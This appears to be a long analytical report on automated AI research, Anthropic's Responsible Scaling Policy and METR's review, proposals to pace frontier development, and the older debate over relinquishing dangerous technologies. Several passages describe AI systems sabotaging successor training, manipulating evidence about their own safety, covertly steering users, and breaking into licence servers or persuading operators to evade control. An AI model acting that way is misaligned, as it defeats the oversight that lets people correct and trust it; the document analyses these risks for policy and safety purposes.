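They worry most about combining evidence. Suppose people start with even odds on whether a successor is scheming, and agents then write ten papers, each of which cuts the odds of scheming by a factor of four. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to about a million to one. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 5 per cent, which is about fifty thousand times higher than if the papers were independent, even though each paper may be careful and correct given its assumptions.

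The August study gives this worry some support. 98 per cent of the agents' methods for sycophancy relied on the same published technique, and 95 per cent of those for power-seeking came from a single family. Human researchers also follow fashions, but they differ from one another more than copies of one model do.

Otherwise the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues deliberately picked failures that tests can measure, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating the rest. They also found that starting the agents from a human idea did not affect the results, which seems to leave people with little to contribute. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents that design tests for AI systems, concluded that people still play a pivotal part, especially in coming up with ideas. The findings are compatible if agents are good at improving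 a score they are given and worse at deciding what to score.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for the fuzzy part. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, but nobody can tell whether it has without a way to check the fuzzy task. The other is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate a claim until they reach a point that a person can decide. Some of these smaller judgements will still be fuzzy, and current schemes have no good method for recombining the judgements when their errors are related.

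### The last piece of alignment work

Conitzer makes the more basic objection that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. If people build a system to do all the remaining alignment research and then step back, building that system is their last alignment work. The combined system is then either aligned with humanity or not, and nothing people do later will change that. He allows one possible exception, a system that consults faithful simulations of human beings, but doubts that such simulations will ever be feasible.

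Supporters of bootstrapping could accept all this and reply that aligning a good AI researcher may be far easier than aligning a superintelligence. That is fair, but the researcher would have to be trustworthy in situations that nobody foresaw. Conitzer points out that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. People discovered these failures because they were still involved. He thinks automated alignment is better than nothing if self-improvement is going ahead anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

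He also doubts that people can do the last piece well without knowing what they are preparing for. His working group disagreed about the conditions for self-improvement because its members were imagining different futures. He sorts these futures into three levels, and a test would have to meet very different requirements at each.

In the mildest scenario, self-improvement produces a much more capable version of present AI, which breaks into computers and proves theorems far more easily but affects the physical world only through connections that already exist. A test would have to show that the system keeps to its permissions even when ignoring them would get the job done faster. Testers can imitate the system's real environment fairly well, since it also consists of software. They can also test the defences of networks and automated laboratories separately, without trusting the system.

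A more powerful AI might run factories full of robots, build more factories and send out space probes, while still reasoning in terms that people understand. Any simulation used to test it would have to cover much of the physical world over many years, because steps that each looked harmless could add up to harm. Reviewers could still read the system's plans and object to them, but the test would then have to show that the system actually follows those plans.

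At the third level, the AI understands the world in ways people cannot follow, even if it tries to explain. Conitzer compares this with asking your dog whether to move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog can tell you whether it wants dinner or a walk, but it cannot understand a question about moving abroad, and won't fully understand what happened even after the move. A test that a person has to judge is of little use here, because the person would not know what to count as a failure. The evidence would have to come from earlier systems that people still understood, and show that good judgement lasts as systems advance beyond human understanding.

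Conitzer knows of no convincing argument about which of these outcomes to expect. A company that prepares for the mildest outcome could pass every test it thought of and still be unprepared for a more severe one.

### Keeping pace

For bootstrapping to work, safety research must speed up at least as much as capability research, and people, or systems they already have good reason to trust, must be able to check its results. Bowkis and colleagues explain that the first condition is hard to meet because capability researchers can usually train a model, measure it and try again, while alignment researchers cannot safely measure what they care about most. Chen and colleagues also think alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a system works for days.

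People already check very little of what AI agents do. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that staff at Anthropic read about 50 records of agent activity a week, out of some 100,000 that automated monitors flag. That is at most about one in a million of all the records. This is less alarming if the monitors flag the right ones, but the monitors are AI systems too. Reading more might not be enough. In a trial Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86 per cent of the time people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

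Suppose AI systems do their share of the research instantly, and people do the rest at the old speed. If people still have to do 10 per cent of capability research, it can go at most 10 times as fast as before. If they have to do 30 per cent of safety research, because more of it depends on fuzzy judgement, it can go at most 3.3 times as fast. A year's worth of capability research would then take about five weeks, and the safety research that used to be done in the same year would take nearly sixteen. The company would have to hold its successors back by more than ten weeks for each such year of progress, or let agents make the remaining judgements too and lose its means of checking them.

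## Can audits, company rules and agreed speed limits keep control of the process?

A company whose safety research has fallen behind may have to hold back a finished successor for weeks or months while its rivals carry on, and somebody has to make that decision. In 2024, scientists from several countries, including winners of the Turing Award in computer science, suggested a red line that no AI system should be able to improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and help. The proposal doesn't specify who gives the approval, what evidence they need, or what happens if a company goes ahead without it.

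### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic first issued its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary set of rules, in September 2023. Early versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. A 2025 version set conditions for deployment that applied regardless of what rivals were doing. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were still far enough below certain thresholds. Otherwise it first had to put stronger safeguards in place and assess the model again.

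That changed on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. In the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

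Every company can make the same argument. If each will stop only when the others do, they may all keep going even though they would all prefer to stop. Anthropic would prefer to solve this by having third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough, but the companies will make those decisions themselves until someone else has the authority.

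The change upset people who had trusted the old promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A post defending the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also concedes that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself. Both accounts can be true, and they suggest that outsiders should not rely on a promise the company can rewrite.

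### What counts as "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to the policy in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for systems that could fully automate entry-level research and one for systems that could dramatically accelerate progress. It reworded the threshold in April and July 2026, and admits that a usable definition has been hard to write.

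Under the July wording, Anthropic can reach the threshold with a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It can also get there through what it calls "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI.
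2. The pace is also double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models.
3. The automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
4. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The second condition matters if progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose the fastest rate before AI helped was 15 points a year on some index of capability. The rate would now be 8 points without AI, but AI has doubled it to 16. That is still below the threshold of 30 points a year, twice the earlier peak. Anthropic wants to detect a loop that keeps speeding itself up, and in this example the pace might hold steady.

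Half the progress at the company in the example would still come from AI systems, and a misaligned system could do great harm there. Anthropic has a separate threshold for this risk. It covers systems that a developer relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, for instance by manipulating the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety.

Doubling the pace of progress also takes far more than doubling researchers' output. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, for a combined gain of nine times. At twice that pace, the combined gain is 81 times in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three baseline years of algorithmic improvement in one.

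Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve this. In her simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, and tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thinks the speed-up needed by now may be around tenfold, but she calls this very uncertain.

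If she is right, Anthropic's threshold gives a late warning, because by the time it is crossed researchers are already working as though they had ten days for every calendar day. The company acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder precautions, but the July text contains none for AI research.

### What happens at the threshold

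Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical work on AI development and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI. It also plans systematic assessments of its models' alignment and unusually ambitious security research. It aims for its own testers to become better at getting round its safeguards than all the outsiders it rewards for finding weaknesses.

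The recommendations for the industry go much further. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including its own chief executive or a team backed by a powerful state, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that the models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. By this stage AI systems may have produced much of the evidence, so Anthropic says the argument should allow for the possibility that they manipulated it.

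Engineers call this sort of argument a safety case. It explains, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use, and someone else then looks for gaps. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to stop if the case failed. The rule would work only if whoever judged the case were independent and understood the subject well enough to reject a bad argument.

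Anthropic promises to delay development if it lacks a good safety argument in only two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic would then wait until it matched their precautions.

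The most likely situation falls between these two. Several companies are close together, and at least one has weak safeguards or has not shown that they are strong. Anthropic has not promised to stop in that situation, though it says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover. Anthropic and OpenAI each voluntarily paused some of their work in 2026, but a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide on its own to resume.

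Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision about the company's risk assessments and how to respond to them. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the claim that rivals already pose similar risks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share-offering document that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

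Anthropic leaves much of the enforcement to its staff. At least 200 employees must receive the full risk reports, and anyone who works there can report a breach anonymously. The company says its contracts will not stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Employees can embarrass the company over a bad decision or resign over it, which hurts a company that competes hard for researchers, but they have no power to stop a training run.

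### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed several times during 2026. METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated it fully.

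In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

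*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the share-offering document that followed over about two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. On 10 November the company said it had determined, from its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, that it had met the threshold.

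A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the research.

Anthropic had good reason to act on a forecast. METR's best guess was that the pace had roughly doubled, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Another few months of data might still not have shown whether it was above two, and the research would have continued in the meantime. Anthropic also deserves credit for declaring the threshold met under wording it had made harder to satisfy in July.

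But the consequences of the forecast are unclear. The policy's rules on delay and compulsory outside review apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. If Anthropic has reached that conclusion about its future progress but not about any existing model, the rule on outside review does not apply yet. The rules on delay also cover a model that the company is about to develop, but they depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic told investors that it was evaluating the implications. On 5 November, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, its co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised that a report on where the company stood against its policy would follow in the coming weeks, along with new steps on safety and security.

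Putting the statement in a share offering adds one form of outside enforcement, because American securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to describe the threshold accurately, but the law does not require the company to slow down.

### What outsiders can check

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic shared a lot more than METR's researchers had expected. Readers of the published study see much less than the researchers did.

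| Claim | What the public can see | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled | Index scores, with a margin of error | Most of the evidence METR found more informative |
| AI is now the main cause | METR's guess of 80 per cent, and its view that training compute is not the cause | Most of the reasoning behind the guess |
| No major obstacle will stop progress in the next twelve months | METR's conclusion, in which it has little confidence | The analysis of possible obstacles |
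| Anthropic has met its threshold | The statement to investors | The forecasts for future models |

The arrangement gave readers some protection, because METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted the study and whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR also listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows roughly what is missing, which is more than companies usually reveal in their own reports.

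Even a well-informed review can come too late to affect a decision. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, almost four months after their release. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two unreleased models, one in August or September and the other in September or October. At twice the old pace, that delay covers more than seven months of ordinary progress. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, which is sensible when a new generation takes a year. If generations arrive every two months, one report may have to cover three of them.

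Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if a risk report covers a model past the threshold and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Its own officers decide whether the model is past the threshold, and the officers, the board or the trust decide whether the omitted information is important. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the private version. They may criticize the redactions or the company's conduct as long as they don't reveal confidential information. METR, which takes no payment from the companies, already fits most of this description.

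Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company over a long period, could reduce the delay. Anthropic has committed to admitting them, and McCandlish describes METR's study as a separate project that shows why they would be useful. An evaluator who is present while researchers plan a training run can object before it begins. But the company may still control what the evaluator can tell anyone else, and an objection raised only internally has little effect once management has decided. The evaluators would be much more useful if they could take their concerns to a regulator with the power to halt a run.

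In the United States, no such arrangement seems close. KSL reports that President Donald Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, and the accord that companies signed at the White House in 2026 is voluntary, so they can leave it without breaking the law. A state can go further by making audits compulsory, as Illinois has set out to do, but an auditor who can only report a problem depends on someone else to act on it.

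### Slowing everyone down

Companies that will not stop alone could instead slow down together. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" raised the idea in July 2026. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve AI models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Trump rejected it, as did Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips AI developers use.

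The best argument against a slowdown by willing companies is that developers who stay out would catch up, and the careful companies would lose their lead and their influence over how others behave. Anthropic gives this argument for not pausing alone. Antitrust law could also be an obstacle, since it generally restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce or develop. A slowdown would probably need a government's permission, and perhaps its power to compel the companies that refuse.

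The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is consistent with Amodei's position, because he asked everyone to slow down and did not promise that Anthropic would do so first. Mowshowitz likewise reads the share-offering document as saying that Anthropic will admit the embedded evaluators regardless, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also says that the core of its business plan is to "close the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not. Investors who buy shares on that basis will expect it to carry out the plan.

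Amodei describes another way for good practice to spread, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for measures that take little effort, such as publishing a report. It seems much less likely to work for a delay of several months, which would hurt a company far more than losing a few recruits.

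Mowshowitz objects to this claim in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic can lead this race only by also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to go faster. He considers even Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate. The essay he discusses is a sequel in which Amodei turns to legislation and lists five elements that an effective law should contain at a minimum. Amodei also opposes broad preemption, a federal law that would cancel most state laws on AI.

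Some people at competing companies are willing to discuss the danger together. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote a 2026 paper with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others on what should happen if automated AI research triggers an intelligence explosion. In November the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause rather than just a slowdown.

An agreement on pace would have to define what it limits, perhaps a score on a capability index like the one METR used. The index would have to cover unreleased models, because, as Peter Wildeford points out in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the acceleration shows up only when they are included. Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up also rose quickly as newer models entered the calculation. The company put it at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 and at 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR then estimated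 1.9. An inspector who saw only released products could have missed most of the change while it was happening.

Counting successors would be simpler. If each company may build one a year, an inspector only has to check whether it has built a second. But the company could respond by making each successor a bigger advance, and reviewers would then have to assess a large jump after months without a new model to study.

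A limit on computing power is easier to verify, since data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, but it would have to cover more than the final training runs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so capping this growth at its previous rate would not have prevented the acceleration. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and limiting that could slow them down.

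Cotra's model gives an idea of how strict such a limit would have to be. If ten times as much labour with the same computing power makes algorithms improve about 3.2 times as fast, halving the computing power available for experiments reduces this to about 2.2 times. To return to the original pace, the company would have to give up nine-tenths of its computing power for experiments. If AI then doubled the researchers' speed, the company would have to give up half of the remaining computing power.

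## What does relinquishment ask, and how did other futurists answer it?

A speed limit that has to tighten whenever AI systems improve would leave almost nothing running after a few rounds, and some people would rather stop at the start. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) asked readers of *Wired* magazine to give up certain technologies before anyone had fully developed them. Most of the futurists who have since written about relinquishment were answering him.

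Bill Joy, who co-founded Sun Microsystems, served as its chief scientist and helped create the Java programming language, did not oppose technology in general. He began to worry in a hotel bar in 1998, when he heard Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always considered this science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil as an inventor, so he started reading about it.

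### Joy's argument

The essay covers genetic engineering, robotics (in which Joy includes AI) and nanotechnology, which aims to build things molecule by molecule. The argument runs:

1. All three fields can produce things that copy themselves.
2. Using them takes knowledge but no rare materials or large factories, so individuals and small groups could cause a disaster.
3. Nobody will have a reliable defence in time.
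4. Therefore people should limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Something that copies itself can turn a small accident into a huge one, whereas a bomb explodes only once. If it doubles every day, one copy becomes more than a billion in 30 days. Joy feared that someone would design a plague, or that tiny machines would escape from a laboratory and consume living things as they multiplied, a scenario nanotechnologists call "gray goo". He also thought it was only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. This is as close as the essay comes to describing an intelligence explosion, and Joy doesn't explain why the step would be small.

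Joy had other reasons to fear robots. Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher, expected robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. A passage quoted in one of Kurzweil's books also disturbed Joy. It describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines make them better, until society is too complicated for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This danger would not require a hostile machine or a sudden intelligence explosion. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. His bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called his actions murderous but saw some merit in the passage.

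Joy thought these technologies were worse than nuclear weapons because small groups could use them, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information. If ten governments can cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk is about one in 100,000. If a million people can do it, each with the same chance, the yearly risk is 63 per cent. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He added that companies, not military laboratories, were developing the new technologies and had strong commercial reasons to continue.

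Joy did not expect defences to work. Eric Drexler, who popularized nanotechnology, had proposed filling the environment with protective machines that would act as an immune system. Joy replied that the system might attack the living world it was meant to protect, as in autoimmune disease. Replication also makes a partial defence much less useful. If a shield destroys 99 per cent of the replicators, the survivors can restore the original number in fewer than seven doublings. Joy also rejected escape into space, since most people would stay behind and the danger might follow those who left.

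He also doubted that building the technology carefully from the start would make it safe. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable, with limited success, and thought people tend to overestimate their ability to design things.

Some of his forecasts were poor. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers, machines that could build almost anything from molecules, was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has achieved it. The argument also has a gap. Even if all defences fail, giving up the knowledge is the right response only if people can do it and doing it wouldn't be worse than the danger. Most replies concern one of these two conditions.

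### What he wanted people to give up

Joy never lists the research he would stop. He thinks humanity would first have to agree on what it wants and where it is going, and could then work out what to relinquish. He probably did not want to end all genetic engineering, since he approves of golden rice, a crop with added vitamin A, if its developers take proper care. But he names whole fields as the source of the danger, so his critics understandably thought he wanted to stop those fields entirely.

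Joy wrote that verifying relinquishment would require inspectors with powers like those proposed for policing biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and that they would have to work online as well as at physical sites. Companies would have to reveal proprietary work, presumably in return for new kinds of intellectual property protection. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction and report colleagues who did, even if they suffered serious personal harm as a result. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy, but past decisions to abandon biological weapons encouraged him.

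He also gives a useful rule that verification is as difficult as telling the forbidden activity from the permitted one. Nuclear tests were fairly easy to detect because they released radioactivity. An inspector who finds a company training a large language model learns much less, because the same training could produce an assistant for accountants or a system that designs its own successor.

### Kurzweil's narrower version

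Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about most of the dangers, and wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. He disagreed with Joy about how broadly to relinquish technology. He considered it unworkable to give up all technology, as Kaczynski wanted, or entire fields, as Joy seemed ready to do.

His first reason is the benefits people would lose. He asks whether we should tell millions of people with cancer that we are cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the same methods. Two centuries ago nearly everyone was poor and in constant danger from disease, and many people still are. Joy accepts that these technologies could cure diseases and lengthen lives, but replies that the gains may not be worth a high risk of losing everything. He quotes Kurzweil's own estimate that humanity has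 "a better than even chance of making it through". A patient might reasonably accept those odds for an operation, but would have no right to accept them for everyone else.

Kurzweil also thinks that abandoning a field would drive it underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. In *The Singularity Is Near* he added that enforcing such a ban would take a totalitarian government. Joy hoped that inspections and whistleblowers would make secret work difficult, and he stressed that no wartime enemy was forcing anyone to race. But he also argued that knowledge alone could be enough to cause a disaster. If so, a small group could work in secret, and inspectors would have to watch almost everybody. Kurzweil overstates his case when he says that underground work would continue unimpeded. Secret groups would lack most of the universities, suppliers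 and published results that make progress fast.

A third reason is that one field is hard to separate from the rest. Nanotechnology comes from many unconnected projects that all make things smaller. Kurzweil, with some discomfort, quotes Kaczynski on this point because he agrees that medicine depends on chemistry, physics and computer science, and that people can't keep only the good parts of technology.

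Kurzweil therefore proposed fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up particular designs. His main example is a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, that nanotechnologists should not build anything that can replicate itself in a natural environment. Kurzweil would combine this with regulation, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance, so even his moderate version involves some loss of privacy.

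Joy and Kurzweil later agreed on one case. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) describes a 2005 article in which they condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus genome and called for international agreements to limit such publications. Kurzweil was thus willing to restrict knowledge if it was specific and dangerous enough. But the genome was already public, and Joy himself had written that ideas cannot be taken back once they are out.

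### Replicators that need permission

Kurzweil's best example of a safer design is the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. An ordinary cell carries the instructions for copying itself in its DNA, but Merkle's replicator would have only the machinery and would have to get the instructions from a secure central server. If the server stopped sending them, replication would stop, even for a replicator that had escaped from the laboratory. The design's safety depends on the server staying secure and on nobody building a version that stores its own instructions.

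This safeguard would not transfer directly to AI, because an AI system that can design a successor can also write the instructions for one, which a replicator cannot do. The company would have to withhold something the system can't think up, and computing power is the most obvious candidate. A central authority could license each training run, and the chips could stop working when the licence expired. This is closer to another of Drexler's suggestions, nanomachines that soon break down unless someone feeds them an ingredient that is rare in nature.

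Such a licence could stop a company from training a successor without permission, as long as the company had no unlocked chips elsewhere. But unlike a nanomachine, an AI system might break into the server or persuade its operators to issue a licence. The system could still improve the software around itself without a new training run, though Ord expects those improvements to run out fairly soon.

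Kurzweil found computer viruses reassuring, although they also replicate. He estimated that the damage they do is less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people get from computers, because defences have developed along with them. Joy had already objected that a virus at worst disables machines or a network, while a replicator in the physical world could do far more harm. Kurzweil answered that people would defend themselves much more vigorously against something deadly. This may be true, but people improved their defences against viruses by surviving many attacks, and a low average level of damage is not very reassuring if one failure would be final.

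Kurzweil was less confident about AI. He admitted in *The Singularity Is Near* that there can be no absolute protection against strong AI, his term for machines at or above the human level, because a greater intelligence will find a way round measures designed by a lesser one. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, complained that the book describes detailed defences against the dangers of genetic engineering and nanotechnology but doesn't adequately address the dangers of AI.

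Kurzweil trusted in gradual progress in an open market, where people accept or reject each step and technology comes to reflect their values. But customers can't reject a system that a company keeps for its own research, because they never see it, and Kurzweil doesn't address this weakness.

### Going faster or waiting for evidence

The philosopher Max More went further than Kurzweil in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute, which he co-founded, promoted using technology to overcome human limits. More pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He saw practically no chance that six billion people would give up technologies with far greater benefits.

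Max More thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because careful people would disarm while reckless ones went on. He argued that open societies should therefore develop the technologies faster and use the lead to build defences. He accepted some voluntary restrictions on dangerous designs and wanted people to think harder about how to limit runaway AI. He also hoped that humans would absorb machine intelligence into their bodies and organizations, so that no separate group of machines would confront them.

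Joy's essay offers a good answer to the call for speed. He thought an arms race was perhaps the greatest risk, because one is very hard to end once it begins. A faster programme also produces defences sooner only if defence is about as easy as attack, and Joy thought destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create. More has a reasonable case on engineered diseases, because vaccines and monitoring can save many lives. With self-improving AI, however, a careful developer may create the danger by building a system it cannot control.

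More also disagreed with Joy about values. He regarded ageing and death as a slow extinction of humanity, one person at a time, and he blamed Joy for being willing to prolong it. He wrote that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and progress, even if it improved the odds of survival. Joy had already argued that near immortality is not the only possible utopia. The dispute is partly about who may take the risk, since people who would accept a risk of extinction for the sake of progress would be accepting it for everyone.

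Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. His column *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) gives examples of technologies whose makers did not foresee their main effects. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor. The American defence research agency paid for the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, so that its contractors could share machines instead of buying more. Both mattered mainly because they let people share information. He added that people can't agree whether cars have been good for society, even with decades of hindsight.

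In the exchange that followed, Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, defended Joy's concern well by arguing that people don't have to predict every use of biotechnology to see the danger in every college laboratory being able to make a new pathogen. Dertouzos answered that technology is like an axe, which can build a house or kill a neighbour, and that the proportion of good to evil people stays about the same. But even if that proportion is constant, a pathogen lets one murderer kill far more people than an axe does.

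Dertouzos also thought that faster chips would not make machines more intelligent, and he saw no technology on the horizon that would. He wanted to hold off on relinquishment until something more than imagination supported the fears, while staying ready to stop if danger was imminent. Joy objected that a breakthrough might come suddenly, so people who waited might lose their only chance to act. Dertouzos's rule supports carrying on less now than it did in 2000, because METR's findings at Anthropic are the kind of evidence he asked for, though they don't show that a catastrophe is imminent.

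### Social controls and regulation

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought Joy had overlooked how people influence the course of technology. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, compare him with 1950s forecasters who expected a nuclear power plant in every home. But protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties drastically slowed nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable until consumers and farmers turned against them.

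*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version of the argument, adds the case of Thomas Malthus. He reasoned that population would grow 256-fold by 2000 while food production grew only ninefold. In fact, population grew about sixfold and food production kept pace. Malthus's fears also helped justify harsh laws against the poor, and Brown and Duguid worry that exaggerated threats could make civil liberties look like a luxury.

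They also answer the claim about replication. Anything that copies itself needs a suitable environment, and people can often change that environment. For example, sanitation limits disease, and computer users can disconnect an infected machine. Early artificial replicators would be fragile and would probably survive only in special conditions their makers controlled.

Joy could accept most of this, since relinquishment is also something a society does. Public pressure led people to abandon or restrict nuclear power and modified crops. But public pressure doesn't always make a technology safer. Brown and Duguid mention that Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds after protests. Hughes argues that sterile seeds were the best way to stop modified genes from spreading into the wild, so the protesters had opposed a safety measure.

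The reassurances about nanotechnology have held up, but those about AI have not. In 2000 Brown and Duguid wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They also cited a survey at a robotics conference in which experts rated the possibility that robots would replace humans at zero out of five. Machines have since learned to converse, write programs and carry out research tasks. The ability to disconnect a dangerous machine is still valuable, but people might lose it by coming to depend on the machines, as Kaczynski's passage explains.

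James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, takes the dangers Joy described seriously but rejects relinquishment. He argues that governments cannot and will not ban technologies with large peaceful uses, and that a ban would also hold back research on vaccines and other defences, including those against natural threats. He prefers global regulation, with inspections, controls on certain publications and penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He also wants public money for safer designs, partly because companies have little reason to invest in preventing a disaster that may never happen.

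This would let useful work continue, but it requires nearly all the same difficult steps as Joy's proposal. Governments would have to open their military laboratories, and companies would have to reveal their secrets. Hughes admits that creating such powerful international agencies may sound as quixotic as abolishing the technologies. Regulating also involves a harder decision than enforcing a ban, because a regulator must judge which versions of a technology are safe enough.

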